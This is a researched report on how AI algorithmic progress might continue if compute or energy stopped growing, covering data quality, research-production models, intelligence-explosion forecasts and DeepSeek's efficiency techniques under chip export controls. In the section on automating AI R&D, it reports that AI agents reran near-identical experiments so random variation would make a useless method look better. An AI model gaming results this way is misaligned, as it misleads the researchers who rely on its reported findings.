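Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that most of the improvement comes from better data. Labs once trained on web text with little filtering. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Labs spend billions of dollars a year on data, which they probably wouldn't do if it made little difference. Better data may explain Microsoft's high efficiency in the MMLU-Pro study, since its small Phi models relied heavily on data generated by other models.

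In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Improving both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

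The test may have exaggerated the importance of data because it used fairly easy questions and very small models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Better training recipes may help large models more than small ones, partly because they keep long training runs from breaking down.

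However, Patel and Han did not test the kinds of data on which labs now spend the most: examples written by experts or generated by other models, and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Most of the collections they compared were selected from the same stock of web pages, and labs can improve that selection only until they have found the best pages.

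Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks core algorithms have improved surprisingly little. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, core algorithm improvements have raised compute efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts separately any gains from better data, methods for handling long documents, software tuned to particular chips, and changes that add new abilities instead of saving compute. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he offers these figures as rough impressions that draw heavily on Gundlach and colleagues.

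As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and the same level now costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better core algorithms | 5× |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

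The last three factors multiply to a 100-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a higher figure for a similar target in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

People inside labs report faster progress. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes points out that at that pace methods would have become 16,000 times more efficient in seven years, and he suspects double counting. For example, when a lab enlarges its cluster, the chips spend more time waiting for one another until engineers find ways to keep them busy again. Amodei might count that fix as algorithmic progress, but from outside, the lab seems to have more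 compute at the same utilisation. However, Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about what labs have discovered, and he may also be counting better data. Or he may have meant only that progress had recently reached that speed.

### Why capability rose in 2025 without much more training compute

Progress didn't slow in 2025, even though training compute was no longer growing quickly. This is evidence against the idea that labs got most of their gains by running the same inventions on more compute. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about six months later, scores 2.65. The best models had previously taken about a year to improve that much. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose a smaller model and put more effort into post-training.

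Much of the gain came from training models to reason at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimate that this improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using 10 times the training compute, which would make it as big an advance as the Transformer on those tests. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for the progress in 2025 than scale-dependent innovations, though both may have contributed.

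That year doesn't show what would happen under an energy ceiling, because OpenAI's total computing capacity was growing rapidly. Its researchers could run more experiments even though the final model took less compute. Reasoning models also use much more power each time they answer a question. Under a ceiling, a lab would have to take that power from something else, so a method that saves training compute may save little or no electricity overall.

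The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes, so reinforcement learning teaches a weak model very little. Forethought points to several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gains grow with compute for pretraining, but no one has yet done the same for post-training.

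The gains from post-training also seem to be uneven. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score that a model could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models exceeded it. The limit estimated from earlier models held almost exactly on four of six tests, but it kept rising in mathematics. A lab with fixed compute might therefore make rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much slower progress elsewhere.

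### What would happen if compute stopped growing

Under an energy ceiling, compute would still grow about 1.4-fold a year as chips improved, compared with 4.2-fold on the recent trend. If efficiency has been rising threefold a year, the pace of progress under the ceiling would depend on how much of that rise came from scale. The table shows this pace on a logarithmic scale, so 50% means that effective compute takes twice as long to double.

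| Source of the threefold gain | Efficiency gain under the ceiling | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods that work equally well at any scale | 3.0× | 4.2× | 57% |
| Half from new methods, half from scale | 2.0× | 2.8× | 40% |
| Old methods that improve with scale | 1.3× | 1.8× | 23% |

With no ceiling, effective compute would grow 12.6 times a year in every row. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the top row's pace increases to 71% but the bottom row's stays at 23%. The estimates also assume that labs discover new methods as quickly as before, even though the ceiling would leave them with less compute for experiments than they otherwise would have.

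The Rosetta Stone study supports something close to the top row. Ho and colleagues calculate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 units on the recent trend. But they had to assume that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

The findings of Mertens and colleagues are closer to the bottom row. The best model in the last part of their data used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in the first part. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and warn that frontier progress could slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. Their data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the advances in reasoning.

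Small-scale research gives a rough idea of what labs can achieve without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 1.3 times a year. The other small-scale estimates are 1.6 times from Patel and Han, 1.9 times from Byrnes and 2.5 times from Cunningham and colleagues. Most of these leave out recent post-training, and big labs have better data than the public does, so 2 times a year seems a reasonable guess for a frontier lab whose compute has stopped growing, which is near the middle row of the table.

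Algorithmic progress under an energy ceiling could be faster if many methods that work at the current scale are still undiscovered. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of innovations worthwhile, and labs may have moved to larger scales before finding most of them. A ceiling would give researchers time to search more thoroughly at the current scale.

Better data could keep efficiency rising for several years, because experts can write new examples and practice tasks without a larger training run. Generating data with other models, however, uses the same scarce power as training. A lab would have to decide whether a gigawatt-hour improves its next model more when used to generate training examples or to train the model.

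## Whether efficiency research can continue when compute stops growing

A lab with fixed compute could perhaps still double its efficiency each year, but only if its researchers kept finding new methods at their usual pace. They find those methods by running experiments, and an energy ceiling limits the compute for experiments too. If keeping up that pace takes more and more experiments, the yearly efficiency gains will shrink during a long shortage, and the lab will have accumulated less improvement by the time the shortage ends.

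### Why researchers need large tests

Researchers can't reliably predict whether a change to a model will help without testing it. They train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes if the result looks good. Each larger test takes more compute, and a method that works at one size may fail at the next.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran a small-scale version of this process. They trained small language models of two sizes, added various methods to them, and measured the factor by which each method reduced the compute needed. A factor below 1 means the method wasted compute.

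| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (the model compares each word with only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in the network steady) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and faster attention software | 3.48× | 1.80× |

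A lab that tested only the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention, even though it did almost no harm in the larger one. The lab would also have expected the combination in the last row to save nearly twice as much as it did in the larger model. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as that larger model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much any of these methods would help at the frontier. It does show how quickly a ranking of methods can change with model size.

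### The research equation

Economists often model research with an equation in which progress depends on the resources that go into it and on how much people have already discovered. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much a lab gains from running more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

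Growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Each improvement raises A, which slows further growth unless E rises too. Growth can hold steady only when E^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth of E equals β times the growth of A. In the long run, therefore:

Growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If efficiency grows faster than this rate, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the lab can add experiments, and growth slows. The extra experiments speed growth up again if it falls below this rate. If a lab's experiment compute stayed fixed, its efficiency growth rate would eventually fall toward zero, even if the amount of compute were enormous.

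Suppose that efficiency has been rising threefold a year while experiment compute has been rising 4.2-fold. Suppose also that β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last when compute is fixed. The table shows the total gain in efficiency if an energy ceiling then limits the growth of experiment compute to what better chips provide, or stops it entirely.

| Years under the ceiling | No ceiling | Experiment compute grows 1.4× a year | Experiment compute frozen |
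|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| 3 | 27× | 6.0× | 4.3× |
| 5 | 243× | 12× | 6.5× |

With better chips, the gain averages almost exactly twofold a year over the first two years. The yearly rate keeps falling, to about 1.5-fold after three years, and eventually approaches 1.3-fold. The rate would also be 1.3-fold if all past gains had come from scale, but here it falls that low because researchers find fewer new methods.

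### Adding researchers' labour

The equation so far assumes that experiment compute is the only thing limiting research. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which research depends on people as well, with L for labour and α for its weight:

Growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

They use estimates for OpenAI from earlier work, about 0.67 for α and about 0.95 for λ ÷ β, and put its staff growth at 1.6-fold a year. With those values, efficiency would grow about 2.1-fold a year if experiment compute grew 4.2-fold, and 1.5-fold if it grew 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ceiling would cut the pace of algorithmic progress by about 46%, compared with 77% when experiment compute is the only input.

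That result is much milder, but it assumes that a lab keeps hiring at the same rate with far less new compute for each recruit. Whitfill and colleagues think hiring and compute could well slow together, since the same investment pays for both. An energy ceiling is a partial exception because it stops labs from buying compute but doesn't take away their money.

Labour makes less difference to capability as a whole, because no number of researchers can replace the compute used to train the final model. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of compute would slow growth in their measure of capability by about 45% if labour is included, and by 50% if it is not.

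### How far could milestones slip?

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly steady rate, so they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional.

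This conclusion holds only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. In a test within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains levelled off a little among the largest models. Two families are a small sample, and the test covered only how training compute turns into capability. It did not cover whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, a question that matters more under a ceiling.

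The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% seven years later than the old trend implies. Longer and harder tasks are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. A 50% success rate on week-long tasks would come two years later, or seven if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real.

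Compute growth has not yet slowed, so nobody can check the delays. But the steady trend they are based on no longer holds. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 40 minutes for the best model of 2024, 6 hours for the best of 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold per year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold per year. Epoch AI found a similar speedup on three of four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

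Growth of tenfold a year is about twice as fast as threefold on a logarithmic scale. If capability growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have doubled too. But OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute, so strict proportionality looks wrong over periods of a year or two.

It could still hold over longer periods. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which used to get so little compute that labs could scale it up quickly. It projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of total compute. A lab under an energy ceiling could make a similar shift by moving power to a stage of training it had neglected, but could not keep doing so. Time horizons may also be becoming a poorer guide to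 such changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why the starting date matters

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI could speed up its own development. It includes experiment compute, human labour and AI systems that gradually take over coding. In spring 2026, one of its developers ran it with all growth in training and experiment compute stopping on a chosen date. The milestones in the results are an automated coder (AI that can take over the programming in AI research) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

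| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

If compute stops growing in 2027, the wait for the automated coder rises from about three years to twelve, so progress is about a quarter as fast. If compute stops growing in 2029, the wait rises from 1.2 years to 2.2, so progress is slightly more than half as fast.

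Under a freeze, labs keep the machines they have but can't add more. In the model, experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the developer expects that to slow to about twofold by 2030. Two more years of growth before a freeze would therefore leave labs with four to nine times as much compute for every later year of research. By 2029 the simulated labs are also much closer to the milestone. A freeze takes time to slow them down, because at first they have almost as much experiment compute as they would have had without it.

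The developer also roughly explained why the early freeze has such a large effect. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times, an assumption based on interviews and surveys. A hundred times as much coding labour raises it only two or three times. Experiment compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. When it stops growing, software progress gradually slows toward 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the twelve years. Training compute, the other main source of progress, also stops growing, which reduces the overall pace to about a quarter of normal.

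These runs impose a harsher limit than an energy ceiling would, because chips would keep improving under a ceiling. They also depend on opinions about how much experiments matter. The reason the date matters applies better to an energy ceiling, which would delay a milestone less if labs had nearly reached it. If AI is already speeding up research more than the model predicted, a ceiling in 2027 would have effects closer to those of the 2029 run.

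### Many good ideas took little compute

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the compute that researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the number of operations used in the inventors' published experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

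Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The inventors of the Transformer used eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what it took to train Grok 4. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, often because they did the same mathematics faster, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

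Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, all secret research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all post-training research. These omissions are probably large. Denain and Wu's figures imply that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went on things other than the final training runs. It is hard to see why OpenAI would have spent so much if finding good ideas took as little compute as the published experiments suggest.

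Successful innovations are also using more compute over time. Among those that needed a significant amount, the total has risen about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median one will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A 1 GW site with GB300 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour, so a ceiling near today's power supply would still allow an experiment of that size but would limit how many a lab could run at once. That limit matters a great deal if most experiments fail.

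Counting innovations also treats them as equally useful. Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate how much compute several well-known methods save, and they separate the methods that help mainly at large scale from those that help at any scale.

| Method | Estimated saving in compute | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Mainly at large scale |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | Mainly at large scale |
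| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | Mainly at large scale |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.7× | Any scale |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | Any scale |

They conclude that models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, because researchers could still find methods that help at any scale. That seems right, but their table suggests the improvement would be slow, since the methods that save the most compute depend on scale. Even the savings from rotary embeddings and layer normalisation were smaller on the larger test model.

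The Transformer complicates this, because its inventors found it with very little compute and its largest benefits came later, on much bigger machines. Researchers under a ceiling might make similar discoveries, which are the ones most likely to produce a jump when the ceiling is lifted. But they would first have to recognise their value. The Transformer already beat its rivals at translation in the original small experiments, but sparse attention looked harmful in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' models, and a lab with little compute to spare might never have tried it again.

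Barnett also points out that researchers made these discoveries while leading labs had plenty of compute, and would behave differently if it were scarce. They could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner, and choose problems that need less computation. Those savings might make up for part of a shortage, but they would be a one-time gain.

### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

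All of this would change if AI systems could do research. A lab might then have the equivalent of millions of extra researchers but the same amount of compute for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how much the extra researchers would help. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware.

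The usual objection is that researchers still have to run experiments, however clever they are. Davidson restates it using the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can speed up research only so much:

Pace of research = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Today's compute, labour and pace are each set to 1. If ρ is negative, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At σ = 0.83, for example, ρ is −0.2 and research can never exceed 2⁵, or 32, times its present pace.

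| σ between labour and compute | Fastest possible research on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy imply a limit between 2 and about 100 times. For American manufacturing, σ is about 0.7, and researchers at Epoch AI have argued from that figure that an intelligence explosion would soon end. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory and that a limit below 10 times is implausible. The manufacturing data come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. The data also cover only changes in the number of workers, not in their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that research would go six times faster if every employee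 were as good as the best one.

Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and greater efficiency does not let a lab run more of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much rarer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

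The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found weaken that answer, because they could have kept measured efficiency rising even if a shortage of large experiments was making new discoveries rarer.

In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that progress could also be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could increase at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

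### AI researchers run on power too

Davidson's formula holds compute fixed and lets labour grow freely. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so under an energy ceiling each one added leaves less power for testing ideas, training models or serving customers. The Decoder reports that the amount of text OpenAI's researchers generate with its models more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

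How a lab should divide its power depends on how much labour and experiments each contribute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI did all the labour, a lab with a fixed supply of research compute would make the fastest progress by using 55% of it to run AI researchers and 45% for experiments. Giving AI researchers a larger share would slow research down.

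Better algorithms could loosen the limit by reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers. Suppose that compute falls as fast as the compute needed for training, so each doubling of efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same power. In the research equation, L then rises in proportion to A. If the compute supply is fixed and β = 1, the estimates for OpenAI imply that each doubling of efficiency would take about 29% longer than the one before. Without AI researchers, each doubling would take almost twice as long as the one before.

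If experiments come to need less compute at the same rate, as Davidson expects, the outcome depends on whether λ ÷ β is above or below 1. At 0.95, each doubling would take less than 4% longer than the last. Slightly above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, which is the explosion that Davidson describes.

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill warned in 2025 that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise. The assumption about running costs is also generous, because a lab may use part of its efficiency gains to let each AI researcher think for longer.

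### How much AI speeds up research now

AI systems are still poor at carrying out a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time. The best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training.

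The agents also wasted some of their compute. When they made no progress, both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still fell short of its result. For AI labour to replace experiments, AI would have to be unusually good at choosing which ones to run, and these agents were not.

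AI can help human researchers long before it replaces them, and some evidence suggests it already does. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

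For overall AI progress to have doubled in pace, researchers' own work must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute kept growing at its old pace, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. If research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally put the figure at about twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

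It is less clear how much of this would continue under an energy ceiling. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. But experiments use compute too, and Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic was also spending far more on compute each year, so its record can't show how well AI researchers work when compute stops growing.

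Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI systems would have to raise the productivity of research labour. Under a ceiling, experiment compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, so it would fall another factor of three behind its old path each year. To keep research effort on its old path, labour would have to be about 2.5 times more productive than otherwise after one year, 15 times after three years and 90 times after five. A tenfold gain, about what Cotra thinks Anthropic already has, would be enough for roughly two and a half years. It would have to come on top of the gains that labs have already made, and the AI systems providing it would also need power.

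## What AI labs short of compute have done

Chinese AI labs have been short of computing power since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are the closest available test of how a lab behaves when it has money and skilled researchers but can't buy enough compute. They are still a poor experiment, because the rules have changed several times and labs have found ways around them.

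The restrictions work like rationing because they limit access to chips but not capital. This kind of limit should push a lab hardest toward efficiency. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, was considering a $5 billion share listing involving Western banks. Moonshot can't legally buy NVIDIA's best chips, however much money it raises.

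### How a chip limit differs from a power limit

A lab short of power can still replace its chips with more efficient ones, which multiplies its compute by about 1.4 each year on the same electricity. Export controls restrict the quality of chips as well as their number, so Chinese labs lose much of that growth, but they have plenty of electricity and can run less efficient chips.

A lab short of chips wants each one to do as much as possible, even if it uses more electricity, whereas a lab short of electricity wants more work from each joule. Only methods that need fewer operations help both labs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, got more from each chip by writing software for its 2026 model that makes the chip calculate, read memory and send data at the same time. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this made inference up to 1.96 times as fast, but the chips then drew so much power that they had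 to slow down. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to allow for more power in future designs.

Export controls also don't limit the compute of the strongest labs in the world. Chinese researchers can read American papers, study American products and train on the output of American models. If an energy ceiling limited every serious competitor, no lab would be far enough ahead for the others to copy.

Finally, Chinese labs are much shorter of compute than American labs would be under a ceiling near today's American power supply. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the company famous, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 1 GW site in the first section's example could do that much computation in under four hours.

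### Three ways DeepSeek stretched its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with export rules. DeepSeek's engineers report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that the links between H800s in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The engineers had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over 2,000.

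The biggest saving in computation came from mixture-of-experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word). In most layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted results. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

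Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This tenfold difference exaggerates V3's efficiency, because Llama is widely thought to have used compute wastefully. V3 needs 37% less than Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which takes 394 billion operations per token and, like Llama, uses all its parameters for each one.

The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek divided the experts among eight machines and sent each token to at most four. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. Because the H800's links were too slow, it avoided splitting single calculations across several chips during training. These measures are the clearest sign of the shortage in V3's design. In V4, DeepSeek removed the four-machine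 limit and organised the work differently, which shows how quickly such a method can lose its value.

DeepSeek's second method reduces the memory a model needs for attention, the step in which it uses information from earlier text. For every token, a model normally stores keys, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information to pass on. V3 instead multiplies its representation of the token by a learned matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. It stores only that list and a small record of the token's position, then uses other learned matrices to recover the keys and values when it needs them.

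The method stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. It helps mostly when a model is generating text, because chips then spend more time fetching stored data than calculating. That makes it cheaper to serve customers and to train reasoning models, which learn by generating huge numbers of attempted solutions. The method does little to reduce the number of operations in pretraining.

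DeepSeek took the idea further in V4 by merging the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. In some layers, the model then reads only the entries that a quick scoring step picks as most relevant. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and read every entry. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve detail in the text it is working on. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. The savings would be smaller on short texts, where attention accounts for less of the computation.

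The third method is to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take up and in theory doubles the speed of most calculations. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so scaling a long list of numbers to fit the largest one rounds many of the small ones to zero. DeepSeek splits the numbers into small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, and scales each group separately, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

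Another problem was that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software moves each running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and it keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the result with 16-bit numbers.

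### What efficiency did not replace

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, excluding all earlier research and experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training compute and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore looks like a skilful use of known methods, although many people took its reported cost as proof that DeepSeek had escaped the usual relationship between compute and model size.

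*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that the model knows less about the world than the best American ones "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and says DeepSeek plans to fix this with more pretraining compute. DeepSeek used more in V4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for the larger V4 model. DeepSeek's training compute roughly tripled in about a year and a half. At the frontier trend of 4.2 times a year, it would have grown almost ninefold.

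Other Chinese labs have also pursued efficiency alongside larger models rather than in place of them. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot planned to make Kimi K4 much larger than Kimi K3, which it had launched in July 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses attention memory still further, and DeepSeek describes it as a starting point for more scaling.

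Until November 2026, Chinese labs could use American chips without importing them by renting data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for such rentals above a certain size. The German news site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. V3's training run was small, but it would still take five months on 750 chips as fast as the H100.

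Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company expect that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027, KIberblick reports. These insiders would expect a much shorter delay if they thought Moonshot's researchers could make up for the missing chips with better methods. They are unnamed and may be wrong about how well the company will adapt, but they know its research better than outsiders do.

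Z.ai, another Chinese lab, is a more hopeful example. Four days after the rule took effect, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The design came too soon to be a response to the rule, but it may be a response to the longer compute shortage. Z.ai had not given up on larger models, and was also trying to finish GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters.

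### Did the shortage cause the efficiency?

Other researchers invented most of the ideas behind DeepSeek's V3. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, when they had plenty of chips. NVIDIA's software already supported 8-bit training, although nobody had released an open large model trained that way. The shortage gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make these methods work together at scale, which itself required invention. Similarly, appliance makers in the 1970s already knew how to build some of the efficient models they began to sell when energy prices rose.

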